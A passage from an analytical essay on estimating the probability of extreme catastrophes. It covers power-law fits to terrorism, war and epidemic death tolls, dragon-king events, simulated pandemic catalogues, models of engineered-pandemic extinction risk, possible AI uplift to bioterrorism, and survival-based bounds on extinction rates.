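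### How the method works

The analyst first chooses a threshold *u* and discards every event below it. Small events are so numerous that they would dominate the fit, and they may follow a different curve from large ones. A high threshold avoids this problem but leaves fewer events to fit.

The next step is to fit a curve to the events that remain. The standard choice is the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

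P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *X* is the size of an event, and the left side is the chance that an event above the threshold also exceeds size *x*. The scale σ sets how far events typically exceed the threshold. The shape ξ sets how slowly the chance falls at very large sizes, and it is positive for the data discussed here.

The use of this curve is supported by a theorem that Cirillo and Taleb (2015) explain in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. For a large class of distributions, sizes above a high enough threshold approximately follow the curve, whatever the smaller events look like. Raising the threshold further should then not change ξ, so analysts look for a threshold above which their estimate of ξ is stable.

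When x is large, the chance of an event larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), where 1/ξ is called the *tail exponent*. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare if the exponent is 1, but only about three times as rare if it is 0.5.

To get an uncertainty range, the analyst resamples the data by drawing the same number of events at random from the record, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and then refits the curve. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the answers gives the range. Finally, the analyst reads off the chance of an event larger than *x* and multiplies it by the rate of events above the threshold.

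Suppose a century of records contains 100 wars with more than 1,000 deaths, and the fit gives ξ = 1 and σ = 1,000. The chance that a given war of this kind kills more than a million people is (1 + 999,000/1,000)^(−1), or one in 1,000. At one such war a year, the chance of at least one that deadly in a century is about 10%.

With 100 events, resampled estimates of the tail exponent would typically range from about 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the effect of this variation, with σ set to 1,000 × ξ so that the curve is a pure power law.

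| Tail exponent | Chance that a war exceeds 1 million deaths | Chance that it exceeds 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16 million |

Changing the exponent by 0.2 changes the first estimate fourfold and the second 16-fold. Fitting σ separately would widen the ranges. These ranges, like those for cyber losses, don't account for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape.

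### Terrorist attacks and the size of 9/11

There are far more terrorist attacks than wars to extrapolate from. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as 9/11 had been. They took the 2,749 deaths in New York as their benchmark and removed that attack from the data before fitting their models. The deadliest remaining event was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

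They fitted a power law and two alternatives, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, rather than the generalized Pareto distribution. Both alternatives eventually fall faster than any power law. They could not determine from the data which of the three was correct.

The simplest version of the calculation uses the 994 events that killed at least 10 people, for which the tail exponent was 1.4. (The paper gives 2.4, the exponent of the density curve, which is always larger by one.) The chance that a given event in this group kills at least 2,749 people is therefore (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 does so is 32%.

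Resampling 10,000 times for each curve gave these estimates for the whole period:

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The paper's headline range of 11 to 35% covers only the four best estimates, and the intervals around them run from 6% to 67%. The estimate from a second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, was 53%. For attacks in economically developed countries alone, the estimate was 3% when the algorithm chose the threshold and 23% when the researchers fixed it at 10 deaths.

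Clauset and Woodard call their conclusion highly robust. That is fair for their main question, whether 9/11 was so improbable that it must be a statistical outlier, although the probability itself is much less robust. They set the cut-off for an outlier at around 1%, and all of these estimates are above it.

The occurrence of 9/11 does little to validate the range. An attack of that size was about three times as likely if the true chance was 35% rather than 11%, so its occurrence only mildly favours the higher figure. The researchers also chose the benchmark because the attack had happened. They report a similar rate using only data from before 9/11, which is closer to a real forecast, but one outcome cannot show whether a method is calibrated.

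Simulated data allow a better test, because the true probability is known. Clauset and Woodard found that their algorithm estimated this probability well when the data came from a power law. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tried six setups with 1,000 simulated data sets each. The 90% intervals contained the true probability roughly as often as they should in four setups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One of these two used data from a generalized Pareto distribution, whose tail is almost the same as a power law's. The algorithm tended to set the threshold too low and make the tail too heavy. So a 90% interval can be much too narrow even when the curve is nearly right.

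The forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended mostly on the number of attacks. Deadly events had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%. With 400 deadly events a year, the three curves gave a 4 to 12% chance of another attack the size of 9/11 within the decade. With 2,000 a year they gave 19 to 46%, and with 10,000 a year 64 to 94%. No single terrorist attack killed that many people in those ten years, which was the more likely outcome even if the chance of such an attack was 46%.

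All these figures treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that discussants of the paper questioned this assumption. Some evidence suggests that at least the exponent is stable. According to *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, a mathematical model published in 2005 predicted a tail exponent near 1.5 for fatalities within any given conflict, and several later conflicts and data sets have matched it. These matches support the exponent over the range of sizes in those data, but can't show that it holds beyond that range.

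### Wars and infinite averages

The tail is heavier for wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. If the process that generates wars does not change, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

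If the exponent is below 1, the fitted curve has an infinite average. At 0.53, wars ten times as large are only 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about three times as much to the average as the step before it, and the contributions never stop growing.

The average death toll of recorded wars therefore never converges. It can look stable for decades and then jump when one enormous war breaks out. The median interstate war in these data killed 7,900 people in battle, whereas the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Averaging past wars will usually underestimate expected deaths, because most periods lack the very large wars that dominate the true average. Terrorism is less extreme. With an exponent of 1.4, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so estimates of the average converge slowly.

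Clauset also extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports a median wait of 1,339 years for such a war, with a 5% chance of one within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000. In the interview, Clauset warned against using the figure as a prediction. He said human history is long enough for such a war to have happened already, and took its absence as a sign that the rules of conflict had changed at some point. A simpler explanation is that fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800, a limit the power law doesn't take into account.

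### Correcting for a limited population

Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 casualties each, counting civilians as well as soldiers and including mass killings by dictatorships. Above 25,000 casualties, ξ was about 1.5, a tail exponent of 0.67. This again implies an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore built that limit into their analysis.

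Simply cutting the curve off at the world's population would leave a distribution that the standard methods don't fit. Cirillo and Taleb instead stretched the scale on which they measured casualties:

Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

*Y* is the number of casualties, rescaled to today's population, *L* is the lower threshold and *H* is the world population, which they put at 7.2 billion. The formula hardly changes the figures for ordinary wars but greatly increases those close to *H*. If *L* is small, *Z* is 1.005% of the world population for a war that kills 1% of humanity, 69% for one that kills half, 461% for one that kills 99% and infinite for one that kills everyone. Because *Z* has no upper limit, they could fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it, convert the result back into casualties and calculate an average, which was now finite.

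They call this the *shadow mean*. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled casualties, the shadow mean was 37 million and the simple average was 18 million. The ratio between the two was larger at lower thresholds, and at 50,000 the shadow mean was almost three times the simple average.

More than a third of the shadow mean comes from hypothetical wars that would kill more than half of humanity. The fitted values imply that roughly one in 440 conflicts above the threshold would be that deadly, whereas the deadliest conflict in the data, relative to population, killed 19% of the people alive at the time. The correction rules out an impossible answer, but the shadow mean still assumes that one curve holds from regional wars to near-extinction.

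The historical figures are also unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of such errors by varying the death tolls within their published ranges and by randomly removing up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. In more than 99% of the reduced samples, ξ stayed above 1. Errors in the record are therefore unlikely to explain the heavy tail. These checks do not show whether the curve keeps the same shape beyond the largest war.

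### Whether the rules of war have changed

No war since 1945 has been as large as the Second World War, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. Clauset tested the idea by simulating histories in which the underlying risk of war stayed constant. From 1940 to 2003, only five wars began that killed more than about 26,600 people in battle. In 62% of the simulations, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as this. He calculated that the pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

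A test that needs another century of data to detect a change is weak evidence that no change has occurred. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort later reanalysed the wars Clauset had studied, in a post for the University of Oslo. He found that two curves, split at 1965, during the Vietnam War, described the large wars better than a single curve. The tail exponent was 0.45 before that date and 0.93 after it.

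This difference greatly changes the forecast. Given Hjort's exponents and the number of large wars in each period, a war the size of the Second World War would occur about once in 130 years under the earlier conditions and once in 3,600 years under the later ones. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the split, but he chose the date by searching for the clearest contrast, which makes a low p-value easier to get. His general test for any change over time was not significant. Researchers also disagree about when any change occurred. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910, 1950, 1965 and 1994 as proposed dates. The records are consistent both with no change and with a change large enough to make the 43% figure badly wrong.

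### Ordinary events that kept growing, or dragon kings

Tail extrapolation assumes that the largest events come from the same process as smaller ones. On this view, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one and grows larger only because the rupture happens to keep spreading.

Some evidence from wars supports this. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become large. Large wars usually escalated to their size, rather than starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of a conflict, annual deaths had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling or worse, and about a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Decreases were about as likely as increases. When the researchers simulated civil wars by drawing first-year deaths, durations and yearly changes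 from the record, the death tolls closely matched the real ones. Simulations without escalation produced too few wars of intermediate size.

Repeated multiplication can therefore generate very large wars without any special cause. But the study also found that the process can change with size. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits or money, whereas large wars between states showed no such tendency. Extrapolating from small civil wars without accounting for this would overestimate the largest ones. The evidence on interstate wars is thinner, with yearly changes available for only 18 of them, so the researchers adapted the civil war model. It matched the largest interstate wars best when they multiplied the starting deaths by 20 and let escalation run twice as fast.

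In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette argues that some of the largest events differ in kind from smaller ones. He calls them *dragon kings*, events that an extra mechanism, often a positive feedback, has amplified beyond the curve that fits their smaller counterparts. When a material under stress develops small cracks, for example, the energies of the cracks follow a power law. The final rupture then releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it, an amount that no one could have predicted by extrapolating the curve.

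His financial example shows how an extrapolation can fail even with plentiful data. The Nasdaq share index falls 10% in one day about once in four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, and would happen about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of that size or larger have happened within a few decades. During a crash, one day's losses help cause the next day's, and single-day statistics do not capture that dependence.

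Sornette concludes from this that dragon kings may be more predictable than ordinary extremes, because the build-up of feedback leaves warning signs. Sornette (2026) applies the idea to political crises in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, arguing that forecasters should look for signs that the mechanism has changed instead of extending a trend. It is hard to show that an event is a dragon king. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, describe clear evidence in many systems but concede that the field remains "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

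The 9/11 attack killed about five and a half times as many people as the next largest event in the database. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.4, the largest event exceeds the second by at least that factor in about 9% of data sets, so the size of the attack gives little reason to infer a special mechanism. It does not rule one out either, because an attack with a special mechanism can fit the curve by coincidence. Evidence about mechanism has to come from studying how the attack unfolded.

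The sizes of smaller events give some information about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, provided the same process would cause it. Fitting a curve to those sizes more carefully won't help if the catastrophe would be a dragon king, an extreme event produced by a different mechanism, because the smaller events contain no trace of that mechanism.

### The Tohoku earthquake and the official maximum

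Forecasts of the largest earthquakes can be badly wrong. Before 2011, Japan's official hazard assessment divided the plate boundary off the Tohoku coast into segments and estimated what earthquakes to expect in them, mostly from a few centuries of records. The largest it expected was about magnitude 8.2. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. About 18,500 people died or went missing, most of them because of the tsunami that followed.

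An earthquake 0.8 higher in magnitude releases about 16 times as much energy. Sornette gives a tail exponent of about 2/3 for earthquake sizes in a large region such as California. If the same exponent held off Tohoku, about one in six earthquakes of magnitude 8.2 or higher would reach 9.0. A forecaster who extended the curve would have expected such an earthquake to be rare, but the official maximum in effect ruled it out.

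The assessment reflected the idea of the *characteristic earthquake*, in which each fault segment repeatedly produces large earthquakes of about the same size. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) points out that this idea overlaps with dragon kings, since both treat the largest earthquakes as exceptions to the usual curve, but that a dragon king can span several faults. At Tohoku, treating large earthquakes as exceptions led to an underestimate, because their expected size was tied to fault segments and the rupture spread past the segment boundaries.

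Better analogues were available. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869, which suggested that the written record of recent centuries was too short. Similar plate boundaries had produced earthquakes above magnitude 9 in Chile in 1960, Alaska in 1964 and Sumatra in 2004. Earthquakes must have some maximum size because faults have a finite length, just as wars have a finite number of possible victims. But setting that maximum at a particular size requires a similar physical argument, which a few centuries without a larger earthquake did not provide.

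## Pandemic records and the risk of engineered pandemics

The worst epidemics have killed a larger share of humanity than any war, and smaller ones break out almost every year, so forecasters have a fuller record for natural pandemics than for most other catastrophes. The record for engineered pandemics contains almost no deaths, so forecasters have used surveys, laboratory risk assessments and curves fitted to data on terrorism and war instead.

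### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments ended many of them, and the aim was to measure how severe epidemics become without either. Death tolls are known for 182 of the epidemics. Another 108 are known only to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and only the dates are known for the other 105.

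The researchers compared epidemics by *intensity*, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year:

intensity = deaths ÷ (duration in years × world population at the start)

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed perhaps 32 million people, though estimates run from 20 to 100 million. In a world of about 1.87 billion people, 32 million deaths over three years is 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the highest intensity in the data.

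A generalized Pareto curve fits these intensities over almost four orders of magnitude. Its tail exponent is 0.71, so epidemics become rarer only slowly as they grow more intense. The curve still fit when the researchers altered each historical figure at random by up to 50%. The published parameters imply that about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as that of 1918. This predicts 1.4 such epidemics among the 395, close to the actual count of one.

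The number of epidemics per year is much less stable. Marani and colleagues estimate that it ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 over the centuries, though some of that variation comes from changes in record-keeping. They therefore kept the curve fixed and let the rate vary. At the rate around 1918, an epidemic that intense would occur every 181 years on average. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, the average wait is about 879 years, with a 95% interval of 730 to 1,081 years.

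Marani and colleagues originally published a wait of 400 years. The journal then issued *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected paper more than doubles that figure but leaves the exponent unchanged. Its summary still gives the old figure of about 38% for the chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, while the main text now gives 17%. Both percentages are for a pandemic with eight times COVID-19's reported intensity, a rough guess at what COVID-19 would have done without restrictions. For the reported intensity up to mid-2021, the corrected wait is 129 years.

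These waiting times hold only if epidemics keep appearing at the recent rate. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases are emerging more often, and calculate that a threefold increase in the rate would shorten the wait for another pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 from 879 years to 292.

### From 1918 to a pandemic that kills most people

With an exponent of 0.71, an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times as rare (10^0.71), and one 100 times as intense is about 26 times as rare. A pandemic 100 times as intense as that of 1918 would kill 570 of every 1,000 people a year, or 57% of humanity if it lasted a year. The average wait for one would be about 23,000 years (879 × 26), which corresponds to a 0.4% chance per century.

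The original 400-year figure would give about 10,500 years. Marani and colleagues similarly estimated the wait for a pandemic killing most people at less than 12,000 years in an April 2021 conference abstract, assuming that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. The yearly probabilities in the abstract match the uncorrected paper, so the correction should roughly double this estimate too.

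The published intervals understate the uncertainty because they cover only errors in the historical figures. The fit uses only the 151 epidemics above its lower threshold. By the usual formula for sampling error, the exponent is between about 0.63 and 0.83, one standard error either way. Across that range, the estimated wait varies from 16,000 to 40,000 years, and doubt about the shape of the curve adds further uncertainty.

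No pandemic has killed most of humanity in about 5,000 years of written history, but this is only weak evidence that such pandemics are rare. If one came every 23,000 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 years would be 80%, and if one came every 10,500 years, it would still be 62%. The written record is strong evidence only against average intervals shorter than about 1,700 years. Humanity's much longer survival sets a tighter limit on natural pandemics.

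The closest historical case is the Black Death, which is outside the data because it came before 1600. It killed roughly 140 million people when the world population was about 400 million. If those deaths were spread over 20 years, its intensity was about three times that of the 1918 flu. On the fitted curve, at today's rate of epidemics, an event that intense would recur about every 2,000 years, which is fairly close to the historical frequency. But a pandemic that killed 57% of humanity in a year would be more than 30 times as intense as the Black Death, and there is no historical evidence on whether the curve holds at that intensity.

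### Whether the curve bends

One objection is that there have been fewer severe pandemics than a plain power law implies. On this view, a better fit is a curve with a cutoff, which follows the power law over most of the range and then falls faster. Such a curve makes a pandemic that kills most people far less likely. However, this shortfall is hard to establish from so few severe pandemics.

The largest recorded epidemics do little to settle which distribution epidemic deaths follow. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method they had used for wars to 2,500 years of epidemics and concluded that deaths are "extremely fat-tailed", meaning they follow a power law at large sizes. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed their 72 epidemics, each with at least 1,000 deaths. He found that a power law with an exponent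 of 0.34 fits the 43 epidemics above 33,000 deaths, but that a log-normal curve fits all 72.

Corral's two curves are both consistent with past epidemics but give very different probabilities for a much deadlier one. Out of 72 epidemics, his power law predicts that 2.4 would be as deadly as the Black Death, and his log-normal predicts 0.9. One occurred, which is compatible with either. The probability that any given epidemic kills at least four billion people, about half of humanity, is one in 94 under the power law and one in 1,400 under the log-normal.

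Cirillo and Taleb included one cutoff, the size of the world's population, as they had for wars. Corral showed that this adjustment changes the largest death toll in the data by less than 1%, so curves with and without the cutoff fit the record equally well. The data can only reveal a cutoff that takes effect at or below the Black Death's death toll.

The record also has large gaps. Between 735 and 1485 the list contains a single epidemic, the Black Death, whereas after 2000 it contains about one every two years. Other epidemics surely occurred in those 750 years. When Corral repeated the analysis using only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, he got similar curves. He took this as a sign that all his data sets were about equally incomplete, not that the gaps were harmless.

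### Simulated outbreaks

A simulation can produce events larger than any in the record without assuming that their sizes follow a single curve. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) built one for *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a paper from the think tank Center for Global Development. Most of them worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

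The model starts each simulated outbreak in a place drawn from maps of where animal viruses are likely to infect people, and draws values for how easily the disease spreads and how often it kills. It then moves the infection between populations along travel routes, while countries detect it, restrict contact and vaccinate at speeds that depend on how well prepared they are. Repeating this produces an *event catalogue* of 100,000 simulated years, each one a possible version of next year. The model estimates the annual probability of an event as the share of simulated years in which it occurs, which is 4.2% for respiratory pandemics that kill at least 10 million people.

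The simulated respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, with influenza accounting for about two-thirds of the deaths. Ebola and similar diseases added 26,000. Most years had far fewer deaths than the average. The 1.4% of respiratory events that each killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68% of all the deaths.

Madhav and colleagues estimate that an event as deadly as COVID-19 has an annual probability of 2 to 3%, or one every 33 to 50 years, and a 40 to 53% chance of occurring over 25 years. The historical curve implies one every 129 years. Scaled to the 2020 population, the 1918 pandemic's 32 million deaths become about 133 million. An event at least that deadly occurs every 200 to 333 years in the simulated catalogue, compared with every 879 years on the historical curve. In both cases the event is roughly three times as likely in the simulation, though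 the comparisons are rough because one method counts total deaths and the other counts deaths per year.

For much larger pandemics, the order reverses. The one-in-100-year event in the catalogue kills 68 million people and the one-in-1,000-year event kills 220 million, so an event ten times as rare is only about three times as deadly. On the historical curve, an event ten times as rare would be about 26 times as intense. The table expresses this difference as a tail exponent.

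| Estimate | Measure of size | Tail exponent | How much rarer an event ten times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law | Deaths | 0.34 | About 2 times |
| Marani and colleagues | Share of humanity killed per year | 0.71 | About 5 times |
| Madhav and colleagues, between the 100-year and 1,000-year events | Deaths | About 2 | About 100 times |

If the catalogue's slope continued, a pandemic that killed 57% of humanity would occur about once every 400,000 years instead of once every 23,000. Some of this steepness is realistic, because a pandemic runs out of people to infect and governments respond to it. But the model draws its values for spread and lethality from ranges based on known diseases, so it cannot generate a disease worse than those ranges allow. Madhav and colleagues also warn that their assumptions about behaviour may fail in a massive pandemic, which could provoke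 a much stronger response than they modelled or cause society to collapse.

At 4.2% a year, the 105 years from 1918 to 2022 should have had about 4.4 respiratory pandemics with at least 10 million deaths, scaled to today's population. There were two, the 1918 flu and COVID-19. If the model is right, the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 19%, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the estimate is too high. Madhav and colleagues would respond that animal viruses now infect people more often, in which case the current risk is higher than the last century's record suggests.

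Their comparison with history puts the annual probability of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic below 0.001%, but another table gives 0.8% for any event with more than 80 million deaths. The first table uses a version of the catalogue that counts only deaths that health authorities would report, whereas the death tolls for 1918 are historians' estimates of all deaths. There may also be a misprint, because the same row gives a ten-year probability of "<1%", which fits an annual figure of 0.1% better. Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions because much of the data and code is proprietary. The published confidence intervals don't help, because they reflect only the limited number of simulated years and leave out errors in the model.

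The catalogue leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks altogether. Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound partly for that reason.

### Three models of extinction by engineered pandemic

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to estimate the risk of engineered pandemics, starting from records of past biological attacks and crimes. One review lists 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. Only one, the 2001 anthrax letters, was deadly, and it killed five people. The same review lists 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015, with one death in total. States used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000, about once every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved that rate to 10% a year because many cases came during great-power wars and most predate the treaty that bans such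 weapons.

No incident in these records came close to threatening humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction with three models, the last of which has two versions.

| Model | Inputs from data or earlier studies | Main assumptions | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Median answer at a 2008 conference | The answers carry real information | 2% by 2100 |
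| Laboratory research | 0.002–0.1% annual chance that an accident in US research starts a pandemic; similar risk from misuse | The US does a quarter of the research; 1 pandemic in 10,000 causes extinction | 0.000002–0.00008% a year |
| Power law for terrorism | Exponent of 0.5; one attack a year | The curve holds up to 5 billion deaths; 10% of attacks that large cause extinction | 0.00014% a year |
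| Power law for war | Exponent of 0.41; one new war every two years | The curve holds up to 5 billion deaths; 10% of wars that large are biological, and 10% of those cause extinction | 0.00005% a year |

Over a century, the results range from 0.00016% to 2%, a 12,500-fold difference. The highest comes from the informal survey. Nobody had checked the participants' calibration or corrected for who chose to answer.

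The laboratory model's result depends heavily on one guess. Its first input comes from a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to account for misuse and multiply it by four to account for research outside the United States, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance of a pandemic. They then multiply by one in 10,000, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary" but consider very conservative. No data support it, and a guess of one in a million would have lowered the answer 100-fold.

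The terrorism model extends a curve from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills five billion. Because the extrapolation is so long, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would make an attack that large about nine times less likely. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, but the figure of one attack a year counts incidents that mostly killed nobody. If deadly attacks occur once in 42 years, as the list of incidents suggests, the risk falls to about 0.000003% a year.

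The war model's estimate, by contrast, is probably too low. Its curve also starts at one death, but standard lists of wars include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the curve at 1,000 would make the estimate about 17 times higher. These two corrections change the results more than many disputes about the exponent would. They also support the warning from Ord and colleagues about flawed arguments.

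Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of ordinary biosecurity spending. They did not present their figures as precise, and an order of magnitude might be enough for that purpose. But the models differ by four orders of magnitude, and the comparison with healthcare depends on which one is right. When they discounted benefits to future generations, preventing extinction looked competitive with healthcare spending in rich countries under the survey figure but not under the other two models.

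### Thorstad's criticism and the argument from selection

The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to high estimates of this kind. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) repeats his earlier judgement that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support for their numbers. He also notes that many of those numbers are orders of magnitude below the 1.0 to 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 that leading effective altruists give. Support for such figures comes from the survey rather than the models.

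Thorstad mainly criticises Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for natural ones. Thorstad finds that Ord lists laboratory escapes, weapons programmes and advances in biotechnology, but never shows how these lead to one in 30. He points out that the Gryphon assessment, about a thousand pages long, models no death toll above 80 million. He also cites an expert's view that the Soviet Union, after 20 years of work, still had no biological weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. By Ord's account, that programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height.

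This is a strong criticism of the numbers, since a list of alarming events does not amount to a probability, but it is weaker as evidence that the risk is low. A reader replied in the comments that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today, and that nobody can have empirical evidence of that yet. The Soviet programme is a partial analogue with a serious stationarity problem, because it shows only what a large state effort could achieve with the methods of its time. Another reader pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so the net effect is unclear.

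Natural pandemics have another weakness as analogues, which is that they arise differently from engineered ones. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing hosts quickly can hinder spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this trade-off makes nature unlikely to produce a disease that combines the worst possible traits. Someone trying to cause mass death would not select for the same thing. Even a perfect record of natural pandemics could therefore greatly understate how deadly a deliberate one might be.

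The argument gives a good reason not to treat the worst natural pandemic as an upper limit. It bears on the size of an event in the basic formula, but not on the rate, which depends on how likely anyone is to try to exceed that limit and succeed. A forecaster who accepts the argument completely could still conclude that the overall risk is tiny, if very few people have both the motive and the ability.

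Even the evidence about motive is in dispute. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and Ord makes a similar claim. Thorstad says this is false. There are so few groups to count that removing one would noticeably change any base rate for such an aim.

### How AI could change the estimate

AI could affect the number of people able to attempt an attack and their chance of success. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes three barriers that currently make an attack by one person very unlikely. The person would have to identify a suitable virus, acquire specialised laboratory skills, and plan and carry out the attack without being stopped. For each barrier, GovAI proposes a threshold of AI capability that would indicate the barrier was weakening.

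Suppose that a lone attacker has an independent one in 100 chance of overcoming each of the three barriers. The chance of overcoming all three is one in a million. AI help that raised one of the chances to one in ten would raise the total tenfold, and the same help with all three would raise it a thousandfold. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. People with the skill to overcome one barrier are more likely to overcome the others, so they start with a better chance and gain less from the help.

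Early research could not supply the actual numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were often speculative or limited in method. It concluded that the literature suggested no immediate risk from the language models and biological AI tools available in late 2024. Much more capable systems have appeared since.

Measuring how much AI helps would still leave the baseline uncertain. Multiplying the lowest extinction estimate of Millett and Snyder-Beattie by 1,000 gives 0.16% per century, which is less than a tenth of the survey figure before any allowance for AI. The baseline for small attacks is much more certain, at about one recorded incident a year with almost no deaths. If AI makes such attacks more common or deadlier, the records could show it within a few years, but that would reveal little about the chance of an attack that kills billions.

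## What long survival says about catastrophes that have not happened

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago. Since then the species has survived asteroid impacts, eruptions, diseases and any natural hazards that nobody has identified. If the yearly risk of extinction from all these causes had been high, humans would have been very unlikely to survive this long. This reasoning gives an upper limit on the risk, called a survival bound.

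### From years survived to an upper limit

If the yearly risk of extinction is *m*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*, and the chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − m)^T ≈ e^(−mT)

If the risk were one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million (*mT* = 20). At one in a million a year, the chance would be 82% (*mT* = 0.2).

To set a limit, the analyst decides how improbable survival must be before rejecting a rate. If that probability is *L*, the limit is

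m = ln(1/L) / T

If *L* is one in ten, ln(1/*L*) is 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 years gives an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. If *L* is one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the limit is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports these as its main results. Starting the survival record earlier gives a lower limit.

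| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit if L is 1 in 10 | Limit if L is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

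The one in ten is the chance of surviving if the risk was 1 in 87,000. The chance that the risk was that high is a different number, because it also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. If the risk varied over time, the limit applies to its average.

The limit also applies only to extinction. A disaster that killed nine people in ten every 20,000 years would have struck about ten times since modern humans appeared, and the species could still have survived. Long survival is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic that kills most people but leaves enough to recover.

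### Checks against other species and past catastrophes

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with the histories of other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for any one species. Hominin species (modern humans and their extinct relatives) lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are consistent with the limits based on 200,000 years of human survival.

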